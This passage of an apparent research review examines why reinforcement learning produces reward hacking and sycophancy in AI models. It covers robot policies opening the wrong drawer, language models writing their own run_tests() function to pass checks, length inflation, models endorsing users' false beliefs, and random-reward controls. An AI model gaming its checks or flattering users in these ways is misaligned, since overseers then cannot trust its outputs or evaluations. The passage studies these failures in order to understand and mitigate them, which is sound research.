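More preference data also improved the gold scores, though Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for its effect. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) addresses that gap, and objects that earlier researchers often treated the proxy as given and did not ask how much divergence its training data could support. On this view, how far the policy can safely move depends on the particular proxy.

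One of Gao and colleagues' results seems to support the distance explanation. When they varied the KL penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so a penalty had the same effect as stopping early. But all those runs used the same proxy, so distance and reward were still correlated. The penalty weakened that correlation slightly. At a given divergence, penalised runs had higher proxy scores but no better gold scores, so the gap between the two was wider. They warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

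### Equal distance, different rewards

A better test is to start two runs from the same policy, give them different reward functions, and check that they end equally far from it. If exploits increase in only one run, distance alone can't explain the increase. The comparison still can't show whether exploits increased because they were rewarded themselves or through spillover from updates on other responses, since changing the reward function changes those updates too. If exploits increase in both runs, the comparison shows little, because both reward functions may reward them.

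Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, made such a comparison with robot policies. In their main task, a simulated robot arm has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The exploit is to open the upper drawer instead, which they call a wrong-object failure. One reward came from Robometer, a model that estimates from images the probability that an attempt succeeded. Robometer detects that a drawer is opening, but its estimate depends little on which one. The control reward came from the simulator, which measures exactly how far the middle drawer has opened.

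Luo and colleagues trained every policy with PPO for the same number of iterations and practice attempts, adapting the learning rate to target a fixed KL divergence per update. The policies therefore moved at similar speeds whatever the reward was. They then measured how far each policy had moved from the initial one. The policies produce a movement by removing noise from a random starting point in five steps. Each step is a Gaussian distribution with a known mean, so they could calculate the divergence from the initial policy directly.

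The table gives the distances and the changes in outcome, in percentage points, after 40 iterations. The experiments started from two policies. One had learned only from demonstrations, and the other, the warm start, had already received some training against learned rewards. The classifier is a small model trained on the simulator's labels to recognise success.

| Starting policy and reward | KL per decision (nats) | Success | Wrong-object failures |
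|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations, Robometer | 2.46 | +10.0 | +10.2 |
| Demonstrations, simulator | 2.33 | +14.5 | +1.9 |
| Warm start, Robometer | 2.15 | +8.4 | +3.8 |
| Warm start, Robometer × classifier | 2.38 | +15.5 | −0.6 |
| Warm start, classifier alone | 2.45 | +15.9 | −1.1 |

Among the policies trained from the warm start, those that moved furthest had no more wrong-object failures than before. When training started from the demonstration-trained policy, the two rewards moved it nearly the same distance, but Robometer produced 8.3 points more wrong-object failures than the simulator's reward (95% interval about ±3.3 points).

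In the Robometer runs, wrong-object failures rose almost linearly with the policy's divergence from the warm start. At iterations 10, 20, 30 and 40, the average divergence was 0.46, 1.01, 1.62 and 2.15, and failures were up by 0.7, 2.0, 2.7 and 3.8 points. These runs alone might suggest that distance caused the failures. But with the classifier multiplied into the reward, the policies had passed a divergence of 1.80 by iteration 30, and wrong-object failures were 1.5 points below where they started.

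The size of these divergences also shows that distance has little to do with the outcome. Raising the rate of wrong-object failures from 14% to 24%, with no other change, would require a divergence of only about 0.04 nats over a whole attempt. The policies moved by more than 2 nats at each of 75 decisions. Nearly all of that movement could have occurred without affecting the choice of drawer.

The simulator runs roughly limit how much the other explanations could account for. They had as much opportunity for drift as the Robometer runs, and they also reinforced successful attempts, which could have made the robot more likely to open any drawer. Wrong-object failures rose by 1.9 points, with an interval of about −1.4 to +5.2, so drift and reinforced success may have had no effect on these failures, or may together have added a few points.

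Luo and colleagues explain the exploit with the weak-optimisation condition that Shapira and colleagues derived, under which a behaviour becomes more common if its mean reward is above the average. Among the initial policy's attempts, the mean Robometer score was 0.61 for wrong-object failures, 0.64 for successes and 0.32 overall. The exploit and success both scored far above the many attempts that opened nothing, so training made both more common in place of those attempts. Luo and colleagues used the condition to predict the results of nine experiments, seven of them before training, and all nine predictions were correct.

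They also changed the reward as narrowly as they could. After each attempt, they put every object that the instruction hadn't named back in its original position in the simulator, rendered the images again and scored them with Robometer. An attempt that opened only the wrong drawer now looked as if nothing had happened. Wrong-object failures rose by only 1.9 points, while success rose by 14.1. Rendering the images again without moving the objects back did not remove the exploit. This is strong evidence for direct reinforcement, because the change removed only the reward for moving the wrong object and success was still rewarded.

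Their second task, stacking a red cube next to a decoy, also shows spillover. The policy chose a cube mainly by its position, and Robometer gave higher scores to stacks that used the cube from one position, which happened to be the decoy's. With a nearly red decoy, training raised wrong-object stacks from 20% to 69%. When training also included scenes with a blue decoy, wrong-object stacks fell to zero, although the near-red scenes and the reward model had not changed. Robometer distinguished the blue cube from the red one, so in those scenes it gave higher scores to stacks that used the cube from the target's position. The policy chose the same position in both kinds of scene, and the rewards from the blue scenes determined which one.

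The drawer result also held on a physical robot, where wrong-object failures occurred in 8.3% of trials before training, 24.2% after training on Robometer and 10.0% after training on the simulator's reward. But the result covers only two tasks, with small, specialised policies. A language model answers thousands of different prompts, which leaves much more room for spillover, and it may drift in ways that a robot policy doesn't.

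### The same loophole under different training recipes

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected the largest set of runs for language models, with 325 GRPO runs on programming problems using models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. They kept the loopholes fixed and varied the learning rate, the number of responses per prompt, the order of the prompts and the model's size.

In most of the runs, the prompt said that a function called `run_tests()` would evaluate the program, but didn't show the function. The model could write its own version, and the check would run it. A program earned 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing either the real tests or the loophole check, so a successful exploit earned the same reward as a correct solution. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva defined the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the responses were exploits.

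Models that exploited more often at the start did not always reach the onset earlier, as they would if the exploit grew from its initial rate at a fixed speed. Some policies with a higher initial rate took much longer, while others rarely exploited the loophole at first but did so much more often soon after finding it. Runs with the same initial policy and recipe also differed, because chance affects which responses the model samples.

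Sampling more responses per prompt could make exploitation start earlier. Direct reinforcement would explain this simply, because training can't reward an exploit that it never samples. An exploit with a probability of 1% on some prompt appears in 15% of groups of 16 responses but in 47% of groups of 64. The effect would be harder to explain by drift, although a larger batch also makes the gradient less noisy and may change how the policy moves in other ways.

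The order of the prompts also affected when hacking began. It began earlier when problems went from easy to hard than under many other orders. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva suggest that this is because the hard problems come last, when correct programs are rare and compete little with an exploit the model has already found. In real training runs that all used the same reward, hacking began 96.6% later on average under four orders they designed to delay it than under four ordinary orders.

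The learning rate is the part of the recipe most closely connected with distance, and it also changed the onset. Eight of the recipes had ten runs each with the larger model. For the one with the lowest learning rate, every split of the ten runs into two groups of five gave both groups exactly the same median onset. This is probably because no run reached the onset before training ended, and all such runs are counted as having their onset at the last step. A lower rate would slow reinforcement, spillover and drift alike, so this result doesn't favour any one of them. It also doesn't show that exploits were rarer at a given distance, because the runs are compared by training step, and a policy with a lower learning rate has usually moved less by the same step.

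The simulator that gave the paper its name may be the most useful evidence on causes. It represents each prompt by the probabilities of a correct response, an exploit and anything else. At every step it samples responses, calculates their advantages by GRPO's rule, and uses those advantages to adjust the probabilities on all prompts. It therefore allows for direct reinforcement and for spillover between prompts, but has no separate term for drift. After fitting it to ten runs of the small model, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva predicted the median onset for the eight recipes of the larger model with an average error of 11%. Using five real runs of the same recipe as the prediction gave an error of 24%.

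A model without drift can therefore predict quite well when exploits take over. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the simulator learns its many adjustable parameters from runs in which advantages and drift occurred together. It could have attributed some of drift's effect to the advantages.

### The direction of the change

In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction of change in a model's parameters that is typical of exploitation. Their preliminary workshop study used one model of 3 billion parameters, trained on mathematics problems with a loophole in the prompt.

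For each weight matrix, they took the total change since the start of training, $\Delta W_t=W_t-W_0$, and used singular value decomposition to split it into a sum of components, ordered by size. Each component responds to one pattern in the layer's input and shifts the layer's output in one direction. They then compared the largest component's output direction at steps 20 and 80. A similarity of 1 means the direction stayed the same.

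The similarity averaged about 0.8 across layers in a run without exploitation. It was roughly 0.2 lower in a run with exploitation, and below 0.1 in a few layers. But the exploiting run reached a proxy reward of nearly 0.9 within about 50 steps, so the two measurements in that run were taken before and after the model learned the exploit. A model that starts behaving differently will probably change its parameters in a different direction, whatever caused the new behavior. The rotation could therefore be a result of the exploitation as easily as a cause.

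In the second part of the study, Deng, Huang and colleagues intervened in the training. They first trained the model briefly on clean examples with supervised learning and recorded the main directions in which it changed. During reinforcement learning, they projected every gradient onto those directions and discarded the rest. The true reward below is the score on problems without the loophole. An epoch is one pass through the training examples.

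| Method | Highest true reward | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Projection, 1 direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Projection, 10 directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

With the projection, the model kept nearly all of its mathematical ability for two epochs, whereas ordinary training destroyed it. This fits the idea that direction matters, but it doesn't separate direction from distance, because discarding most of the gradient may also make the policy move less, and the comparison did not hold the KL divergence equal. Projecting onto the same number of random directions would be a useful control. If that delayed the exploit equally well, the clean examples would have contributed nothing. If it worked less well, the result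 would agree with Moya and colleagues' argument that separating exploits from correct answers takes outside information, which the clean examples supply.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues proposed gradient regularisation, in the second row, in 2026. According to Deng, Huang and colleagues, that work connects reward hacking with sharp minima, which are solutions where a small change in the parameters changes the training objective a lot. Penalising large gradients steers training towards flatter solutions. In principle this affects the kind of solution the model reaches more than how far away it is, since a flat solution can be distant and a sharp one close by. Deng, Huang and colleagues nonetheless classify gradient regularisation among methods that mainly control the size of updates. In their experiment it delayed the collapse without preventing it, as did sharpness-aware minimisation,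 which also steers training towards flat solutions. One experiment with one loophole is not enough to show how well either method works in general, or whether the delay came from flatter solutions or smaller updates.

### An exploiting policy and a benign one at similar distance

The last comparison tests whether one can recognise an exploiting policy by how it differs from an earlier policy, when a harmless policy differs from that earlier policy by the same amount. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, a 2026 LessWrong post, used a 0.5-billion-parameter model that plays a word-guessing game with 156 possible words. The game is small enough that the author could calculate the exact probability of every move.

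The flawed reward gave more for finding a letter in the wrong position than for finding it in the right one, while the true score rewarded solving the puzzle quickly. The comparison required a policy that exploited the flawed reward, but seven attempts to train one with GRPO failed. In the sixth, the reward added up over turns, so dragging out the game earned about 1.2 more reward than solving it quickly. Long games became common during training and then disappeared. The seventh attempt also removed the KL penalty, and the final policy still didn't exploit the reward. Freedom to move away from the starting policy was therefore not enough to produce exploitation here, even with a reward that strongly favored it. But each attempt was a single short run, and a longer one might have ended differently.

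The author then made exploiting policies by distillation, which here means training the model to imitate the moves of a scripted player that pursued the flawed reward. The best of these policies solved 64.5% of the puzzles, compared with 53% for the starting policy, but it took so long that its true score fell from 0.245 to 0.207.

To measure how far a policy had moved, the author recorded 2,000 games by a competent reference policy. Each game's importance weight is the probability of its moves under the new policy divided by their probability under the reference policy. If the two policies are identical, all weights are 1, and the more the policies differ, the more the weights vary. The author then made an existing benign policy less random in its choices, so that its weights had about the same variance as the exploiting policy's (the ratio of the two variances was 0.84). This benign policy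 had a higher true score than the reference, 0.347 against 0.256.

The author tried six statistics of the weights as possible signs of exploitation. Three of them separated the two policies perfectly across 20 subsets of the recorded games, including the effective sample size, which estimates how many of the games still count once the weights are applied. Because a statistic can separate two particular policies without detecting exploitation, the author had set a further condition in advance. A statistic's correlation with the gap between proxy score and true score had to exceed its correlation with distance by at least 0.15. None of the six met this condition. The effective sample size came closest, with a correlation of 0.44 with the gap where it needed 0.50.

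This negative result is uncertain. The gap was estimated from the same weights, and a few games had nearly all the weight for the exploiting policy, which makes such estimates unreliable. The evaluation also used a single random seed.

The experiment shows how much a matched comparison depends on the measure of distance. The two policies had similar variances, but the exploiting policy's weights were much more concentrated on a few games, so by another measure the policies were not equally far from the reference. Matching also failed completely for the two policies that exploited the reward most crudely. When the benign policy was made random enough to match the distance of the worst one, it played too badly to serve as a benign control. Another benign policy, which had only been trained further to play well, moved so far from the reference that its effective sample size fell to 3% of the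 recorded games, while its true score more than doubled.

These comparisons provide limited evidence about reinforcement learning because the exploiting policies were trained by distillation. They copied a scripted player that often made moves the reference policy would almost never have made, so their distance from the reference policy is partly due to the choice of teacher. In reinforcement learning, an exploit has to start among responses the policy already samples, so it might stay much closer to ordinary play.

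## Did human feedback reinforce long answers and sycophancy?

Reward models trained on preference data usually score longer answers higher, and changing the reward changes how long a policy's answers become. Direct reinforcement therefore probably explains much of the growth in length. Sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's false belief, is harder to attribute. Many models already show it before reinforcement learning begins, and the same reward model can score agreement higher on one prompt and correction higher on another.

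### How much of the reward gain comes from length

Longer answers may contain more useful information, so length is an exploit only when the extra words raise the score without making the answer better. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter language models on three sets of preferences. In WebGPT, people compared answers to general questions. In Stack, which covers technical questions, the answer with more upvotes counts as preferred. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers, with instructions designed to make one worse.

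A policy can gain reward by writing better answers of the same length, or by writing more answers of the lengths that score well. To separate the two, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers from before and after training into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared the mean rewards within each bucket:

$$\text{gain at fixed length}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\left(\bar r_b^{\,\text{after}}-\bar r_b^{\,\text{before}}\right)$$

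Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bucket $b$ and $N$ is the total number of answers, counting both models. The rest of the total gain comes from the shift between buckets.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length before training (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Mean length after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Total gain in reward | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Gain at fixed length | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
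| Share of the gain at fixed length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

On WebGPT, nearly all the gain came from writing longer answers, and only 2% remained at fixed length. The 2% figure is uncertain because the trained policy's answers were so much longer that few length buckets contained answers from both models. With a KL coefficient three times as high, the lengths overlapped more and 15% of the gain remained at fixed length, but the total gain was much smaller. Stack answers were already close to the length limit before training, which may be why length mattered less there.

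This calculation shows where the reward gain came from, but not why long answers became more common. If answers had grown longer through drift alone, a scorer that favours length would still have rewarded them more, and the split would have been the same.

### A reward for length alone

Singhal and colleagues next replaced the reward model with the formula $1-|\text{length}/L-1|$, which is highest when an answer has the target length $L$. They set $L$ to 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. A panel of language-model judges then compared each policy's answers with the starting model's. The table gives the win rates, with the mean length in brackets.

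| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length score | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length score, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of 8 answers, no training | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

A reward that didn't depend on content was thus enough to produce most of the measured improvement. But the reward model didn't necessarily work only through length. On WebGPT, the two trained policies had similar win rates, but one wrote answers nearly twice as long as the other, so they had learned different things. The judges may also favour long answers, as Singhal and colleagues acknowledge.

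The last row uses selection instead of training. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens, compared with 118 for the policy trained on length, but won less often than that policy's answers, so training on length apparently changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy had to write more descriptive answers to reach the target length. This would fit the RLCD results, where removing the penalty made answers longer and lowered the win rate to 51%. The improvement in content could be spillover, but the comparison can't establish this because picking the longest of eight favours extreme lengths, while the length score penalises answers that overshoot the target.

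### Changing what the reward pays for

If reward causes the growth in length, changing the reward should change it. On RLCD, Singhal and colleagues subtracted a length penalty from the reward, and the mean length after training was 72 tokens, compared with 94 without the penalty and 59 before training. Changing the KL coefficient had less consistent effects. Tripling it cut the mean length on WebGPT from 230 tokens to 120, but on RLCD the mean rose slightly, from 94 to 97.

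They also tried to keep long answers out of training by replacing every answer over a length threshold with another from the batch. On WebGPT, the mean length still rose from 100 to 127. The reward may have directly reinforced this increase, despite appearances, because answers below the threshold also differed in length and the longer ones could still receive higher rewards.

The preference for length came from the reward models. On WebGPT, the correlation between score and length within a batch was 0.72. Singhal and colleagues balanced the training data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, and the correlation fell to −0.13. But the reward model then predicted human choices only 52.6% of the time, barely better than chance. Apart from length, it had learned little about what people preferred. Balancing the RLCD data lowered the correlation only from 0.67 to 0.62, so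 a reward model can favour length even when the data don't favour it overall.

Newer reward models still tend to score longer answers higher. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.533 between score and length for a standard reward model, and 0.468 for the best of the corrected models it compares. Answers can also still grow during training. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), GRPO doubled an 8-billion-parameter model's mean answer length on a chat benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. When the reward was rescaled to discourage needless length, the mean was 1,178 tokens, and the benchmark score still rose from 77.2 to 92.8.

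Answers therefore didn't have to double in length for the chatbot to improve. But a length penalty limits growth from any cause, including drift, so a reward that neither favours nor penalises length would be a better test of the cause. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes something close to such a reward, a 2024 reward model with two outputs, one trained to follow length and the other to be uncorrelated with it. Using the second output as the reward produced better policies at the same answer length, so the gains from preference training don't have to come from length.

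Judges need a similar correction for length. According to *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), controlling for length in AlpacaEval, an automatic chat benchmark, raised the benchmark's agreement with a large public ranking by human voters from 0.94 to 0.98.

### The dispute over sycophancy before reinforcement learning

Much of the dispute about sycophancy concerns how sycophantic models were before the reward had any influence. In 2022, Perez and colleagues gave models a short biography of a user with stated views, then asked a question with two possible answers and counted how often the model chose the one that matched those views. The questions concerned politics, philosophy and research on language processing, so the test measures agreement with opinions more than with factual errors. The rates were similar for models trained with different numbers of reinforcement learning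 steps, including zero.

Some readers nevertheless took the results as evidence that human feedback causes sycophancy. Critics objected that the plot showed an effect of model size. Larger models agreed more, whether or not they had been through reinforcement learning, and among models with 22 billion parameters, agreement stayed flat or fell slightly with more training. A base model might agree because slanted text is usually followed by more text with the same slant.

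Others doubted that the zero-step model was a base model. In earlier work, the same laboratory had first trained its models to imitate a model prompted with examples of a polite and helpful assistant. If Perez and colleagues had done the same, the zero-step model could have learned its sycophancy from those examples. Perez replied that they had not done this, and that their prompt only labeled the speakers as a human and an assistant. Even those labels may suggest an agreeable character, and he accepted that a single prompt was not conclusive.

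In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) recount that attempts to repeat the result produced conflicting findings. In 2023, Wei and colleagues found sycophancy in large base models from Google, and more of it after instruction tuning. That year, the blogger nostalgebraist found almost none in OpenAI's base models. On the questions about language research, these base models agreed with the user 48% to 57% of the time. Two later models agreed about 90% of the time, but OpenAI had trained only one of them with reinforcement learning.

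Part of the disagreement comes from measuring sycophancy by how often a model changes its answer. Yao and colleagues point out that a model changes its answer only when the user's suggestion outweighs the model's lead for its own answer, measured as a difference in log-probability. For example, a base model with a lead of 1 will switch if a suggestion moves it by 1.2, while a trained model with a lead of 2 will keep its answer even if the suggestion moves it by 1.5. The trained model switches less often even though the user influenced it more.

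With this measure, Yao and colleagues tested 13 models from five lineages at different stages of training. Every base model already gave weight to a claim in the prompt, and more weight when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. But base models mostly kept a correct answer when the user objected without offering a reason or an alternative, while every post-trained model gave up correct answers after objections more often than its own base model did. Perez and colleagues had tested something closer to giving weight to a claim in the prompt, so their result can be right without settling whether later training makes models give up correct answers.

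If the rate of agreement stays flat across training steps, that also wouldn't show that the reward is neutral, because a reward that favours agreement can't raise the rate much when the model already agrees nearly every time.

### Which stage of training adds sycophancy

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) followed three openly documented models through training and tested each version for three kinds of sycophancy. The preference stage increased sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four. The table gives the results on the questions from Perez and colleagues, where 50% would mean agreeing and disagreeing equally often.

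| | Base model | After supervised training | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

These results don't rule out an effect of reinforcement learning from human feedback, because the preference stage in these three models didn't use it. The developers trained the policies directly on preference pairs, without sampling new responses and rewarding them. Some of the supervised examples also came from other companies' chatbots, which had already been through preference training. Human feedback could therefore have influenced the models through the supervised data, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge.

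OLMo 3's largest increase, 11.7 points, came in its last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. If those rewards didn't depend on agreeing with anyone's opinions, the increase must be spillover or drift. But Yang and colleagues did not test the cause, and Tülu 3 gained only 1.5 points in the corresponding stage. The percentage also excludes responses that took no clear side, so it could change if training made the model more willing to take one.

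### Whether preference data favour agreement

Human feedback can directly reinforce sycophancy only if the reward favours agreement. Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested for such a preference in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), using about 15,000 human comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They used GPT-4 to label the responses for 23 features and a regression to estimate how each feature affected which response people chose. Matching the user's beliefs was among the most predictive features, but people also favoured truthful responses, and no single feature changed the probability that a response was chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

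Agreeing with the user is often right, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, checked whether the user's claim was valid. In Anthropic's data, the preferred response was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a margin of 10.6 points. The margin was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on responses, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which was collected in five countries. Much of the margin came from cases where the user was right. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, it ranged from +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena to −2.3 in Community Alignment, so the preference for agreement depends heavily on whose preferences developers collect and how.

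However, a reward model can favour correction on average even when people prefer agreement in most comparisons. Shapira and colleagues show that a standard reward model, given enough data that fit its assumptions, sets the mean reward difference between agreeing and correcting responses to the average log-odds that the agreeing response wins. Suppose that nine out of ten agreeing responses each beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth gives dangerous advice and wins only 1% of the time. The log-odds are 0.41 for each of the nine and −4.60 for the tenth, so the average is −0.09, which favours correction.

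### What happens when a model optimises such a reward

Sharma and colleagues also optimised responses against the reward model used to train Claude 2, an Anthropic chatbot. They first selected the highest-scoring of up to 32 responses from an earlier model (best-of-n). This reduced two kinds of sycophancy: changing a factual answer to suit the user, and repeating the user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model became more likely to repeat the user's mistakes and to give warmer feedback on arguments that the user liked.

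Best-of-n and reinforcement learning used the same reward model but moved one kind of sycophancy in opposite directions. This could be because they started from different models, since whether a reward increases a behaviour depends on which responses the starting model writes. It could also be because best-of-n selected among answers to the test questions themselves, whereas reinforcement learning trained on its own mix of prompts, which could have indirectly changed how the model answered the test questions. Sycophancy was already present when the reinforcement learning began, so Sharma and colleagues conclude that earlier training probably contributed too.

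Another of their comparisons isolates the effect of the reward better. They put a request for truthful answers in front of each conversation before the reward model scored it, and best-of-n then consistently chose less sycophantic responses than it did with the ordinary scores. At the same $n$, both versions are the same distance from the original model, about 2.5 nats for $n=32$ if scores don't tie, so the difference must come from the reward. The comparison shows that selecting with the ordinary scores left more sycophancy than necessary, but not that it increased sycophancy above the starting level.

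In a harder test with 266 common misconceptions, the reward model scored a persuasive sycophantic response above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic response, but for the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time. Sharma and colleagues then prompted a model to be sycophantic and used the reward model to select the best of 4,096 responses. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the selected responses were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% when a perfect judge of truth selected them.

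Shapira and colleagues tested whether the reward predicts the direction of change. They added a false belief to factual questions by having the user either suggest a wrong answer or challenge the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses under an instruction to agree with the user and 64 under an instruction to correct the user. Public reward models scored all 128. The reward tilt is the mean score of the responses written under the instruction to agree minus the mean score of the others.

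The tilt was positive on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, and slightly more often when the user challenged an answer. Shapira and colleagues then split the prompts by the sign of the tilt and applied best-of-$n$ to an instruction-tuned model. As $n$ increased, sycophancy rose on the positive-tilt prompts and fell on the negative-tilt ones, as expected from their covariance theorems.

This prediction could have failed, because they had measured the tilt on responses that a different model wrote under instructions. Its success means that the tilt is at least partly a property of the prompt and the reward model. But the same kind of score both sorted the prompts and selected the responses, so a fairly close match is unsurprising.

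Best-of-n also omits most of the effects in dispute because it doesn't update any parameters. Learning on one prompt can't affect another, the policy can't drift, and selecting a response doesn't make the policy more likely to produce it later. The experiment confirms that selection by these rewards can increase sycophancy, but it can't measure how much of any increase during training comes from selection.

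Shapira and colleagues report that a model was more sycophantic after PPO training than before, but they give only one rate for all prompts together. Since the tilt was negative on most prompts, the overall increase requires either large effects on the minority with a positive tilt or some other cause. Separate rates for the two groups would have helped distinguish these explanations. If sycophancy had also risen on prompts where the reward favoured correction, direct reinforcement on those prompts could hardly explain that rise.

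Their theory suggests a further test. On each prompt where optimisation would increase agreement, one can subtract $\beta\log(m_1/m_0)$ from the reward of every agreeing response, where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average weights, defined earlier, of agreeing and correcting responses. The optimal policy for this corrected reward agrees exactly as often as the base model. If a policy trained on it still became more sycophantic, the original reward's tilt towards agreement could not be the reason. They leave experiments with this correction to future work.

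Bhattacharjee and colleagues changed the reward and updated the parameters, using GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter model on scores from a language-model judge. The judge's instructions either emphasised a value, such as supportiveness, or suppressed it. After 1,000 steps, models trained with the value emphasised showed 2.95 points more inappropriate agreement than those trained with it suppressed. This is good evidence that the reward can affect sycophancy in training, but the effect was small, even though the researchers had searched for values likely to produce it. With randomly chosen values, emphasis sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

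### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, a few days after releasing it, because the updated model flattered users excessively. According to the company's later account, discussed in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (Willison, 2025), the update had, among other changes, added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

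This explanation is plausible, and it would be a case of direct reinforcement if users gave flattering responses more approval. But the update also changed how the model used memories of past conversations and included newer data, and OpenAI thought that changes that looked beneficial separately might have caused the problem together. Memory could have contributed without any reinforcement. In tests of 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points, with no training. The rollback reversed all the changes at once, so its success doesn't show which one was responsible. To find out, OpenAI would have had to retrain the model several times, leaving out a different change each time.

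## What changes when rewards are assigned at random?

Researchers can separate the effect of the information in a reward from the effects of the rest of training by keeping the prompts, optimiser and number of steps the same and replacing each reward with a coin toss. If an exploit becomes as common under coin tosses as under the real reward when the policy has moved equally far, then the flaw in the real reward wasn't needed to produce it. Under random rewards, some language models have gained tens of percentage points on mathematics tests and others have got worse, and researchers disagree about why. Almost all of these experiments measured accuracy rather than exploitation.

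### Why the average update is zero

Suppose the trainer draws $G$ responses to a prompt and tosses a coin for each one's reward, 1 or 0. The GRPO update for the group, without clipping, is

$$\hat g=\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_iS_i,\qquad S_i=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

For any fixed group of responses, GRPO's expected update over the coin tosses is zero, even if the coin is biased. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so the advantages always sum to zero. Every response has the same chance of reward, so all have the same expected advantage, which must therefore be zero. Without a baseline, the expected update is the average reward times the average of $S_i$ over responses sampled from the policy. That is also zero, because raising the probability of some responses must lower that of others by the same total.

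In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove the stronger result that changing the correctness check does not affect the distribution of possible training runs if neither the rewards nor any training decision depends on the check. A random-reward run on programming problems would therefore be just as likely to end in exploits with a hundred tests per problem as with three.

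### Why a single run still moves

Suppose a group of four responses contains one exploit. Of the 16 equally likely outcomes of the coin tosses that assign rewards, seven give the exploit a positive advantage, seven give it a negative one, and two give every response an advantage of zero. If only the exploit is rewarded, its advantage is +1.73. A few lucky tosses early in training could make it noticeably more common. In that run, its own rewards would have reinforced the exploit, but another random seed could just as easily have made it less common. One run is therefore weak evidence of what random rewards tend to do.

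Mao and colleagues also calculated how widely the updates vary around zero. The covariance is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\hat g)=\frac{1-2^{1-G}}{G}\,\mathbb E\left[S S^{\top}\right]$$

For the same policy and prompt, the variance is about 1.76 times as large with groups of four as with groups of eight. The factor on the right depends on the policy and the prompts, so the same coin-toss rewards can move two models by different amounts.

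Independent steps partly cancel, so the distance from the start typically grows with the square root of the number of steps. After 400 random steps of equal size, the policy's parameters are typically about as far from the start as 20 steps in one direction would take them.

The average behaviour can change even when the average update is zero, because probabilities don't depend linearly on the parameters. Suppose random updates are equally likely to triple an exploit's odds or to cut them to a third. An exploit that starts at 10% ends at 25% in one case and 3.6% in the other, so the average over many runs rises to 14.3%. A behaviour that starts at 90% falls to 85.7% on average. This drift is small and independent of reward, and it moves probabilities away from 0% and 100%. In a real model, the direction depends on how behaviour varies with the parameters, so Mao and colleagues' general formula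 can give a rise or a fall.

In practice, the average step may not be zero even though the average raw gradient is, because Adam rescales each gradient using earlier ones and clipping discards some gradients.

### Large gains from random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) drew attention to random rewards with *Spurious Rewards*. (This is Rulin Shao, not the Shao of *DeepSeekMath*.) They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, and tested it on MATH-500, a public set of 500 competition problems. Accuracy rose by 29.1 percentage points with correct rewards and by 21.4 with random rewards.

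They also tried other uninformative or misleading rewards. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who criticise how several such studies measured progress, quote gains of 24.6 points from rewarding incorrect answers and 16.4 from rewarding only the answer's format. Both rewards depend on what the model wrote, so neither is a random-reward control. A format reward, for instance, can directly reinforce the format that the test's answer checker expects.

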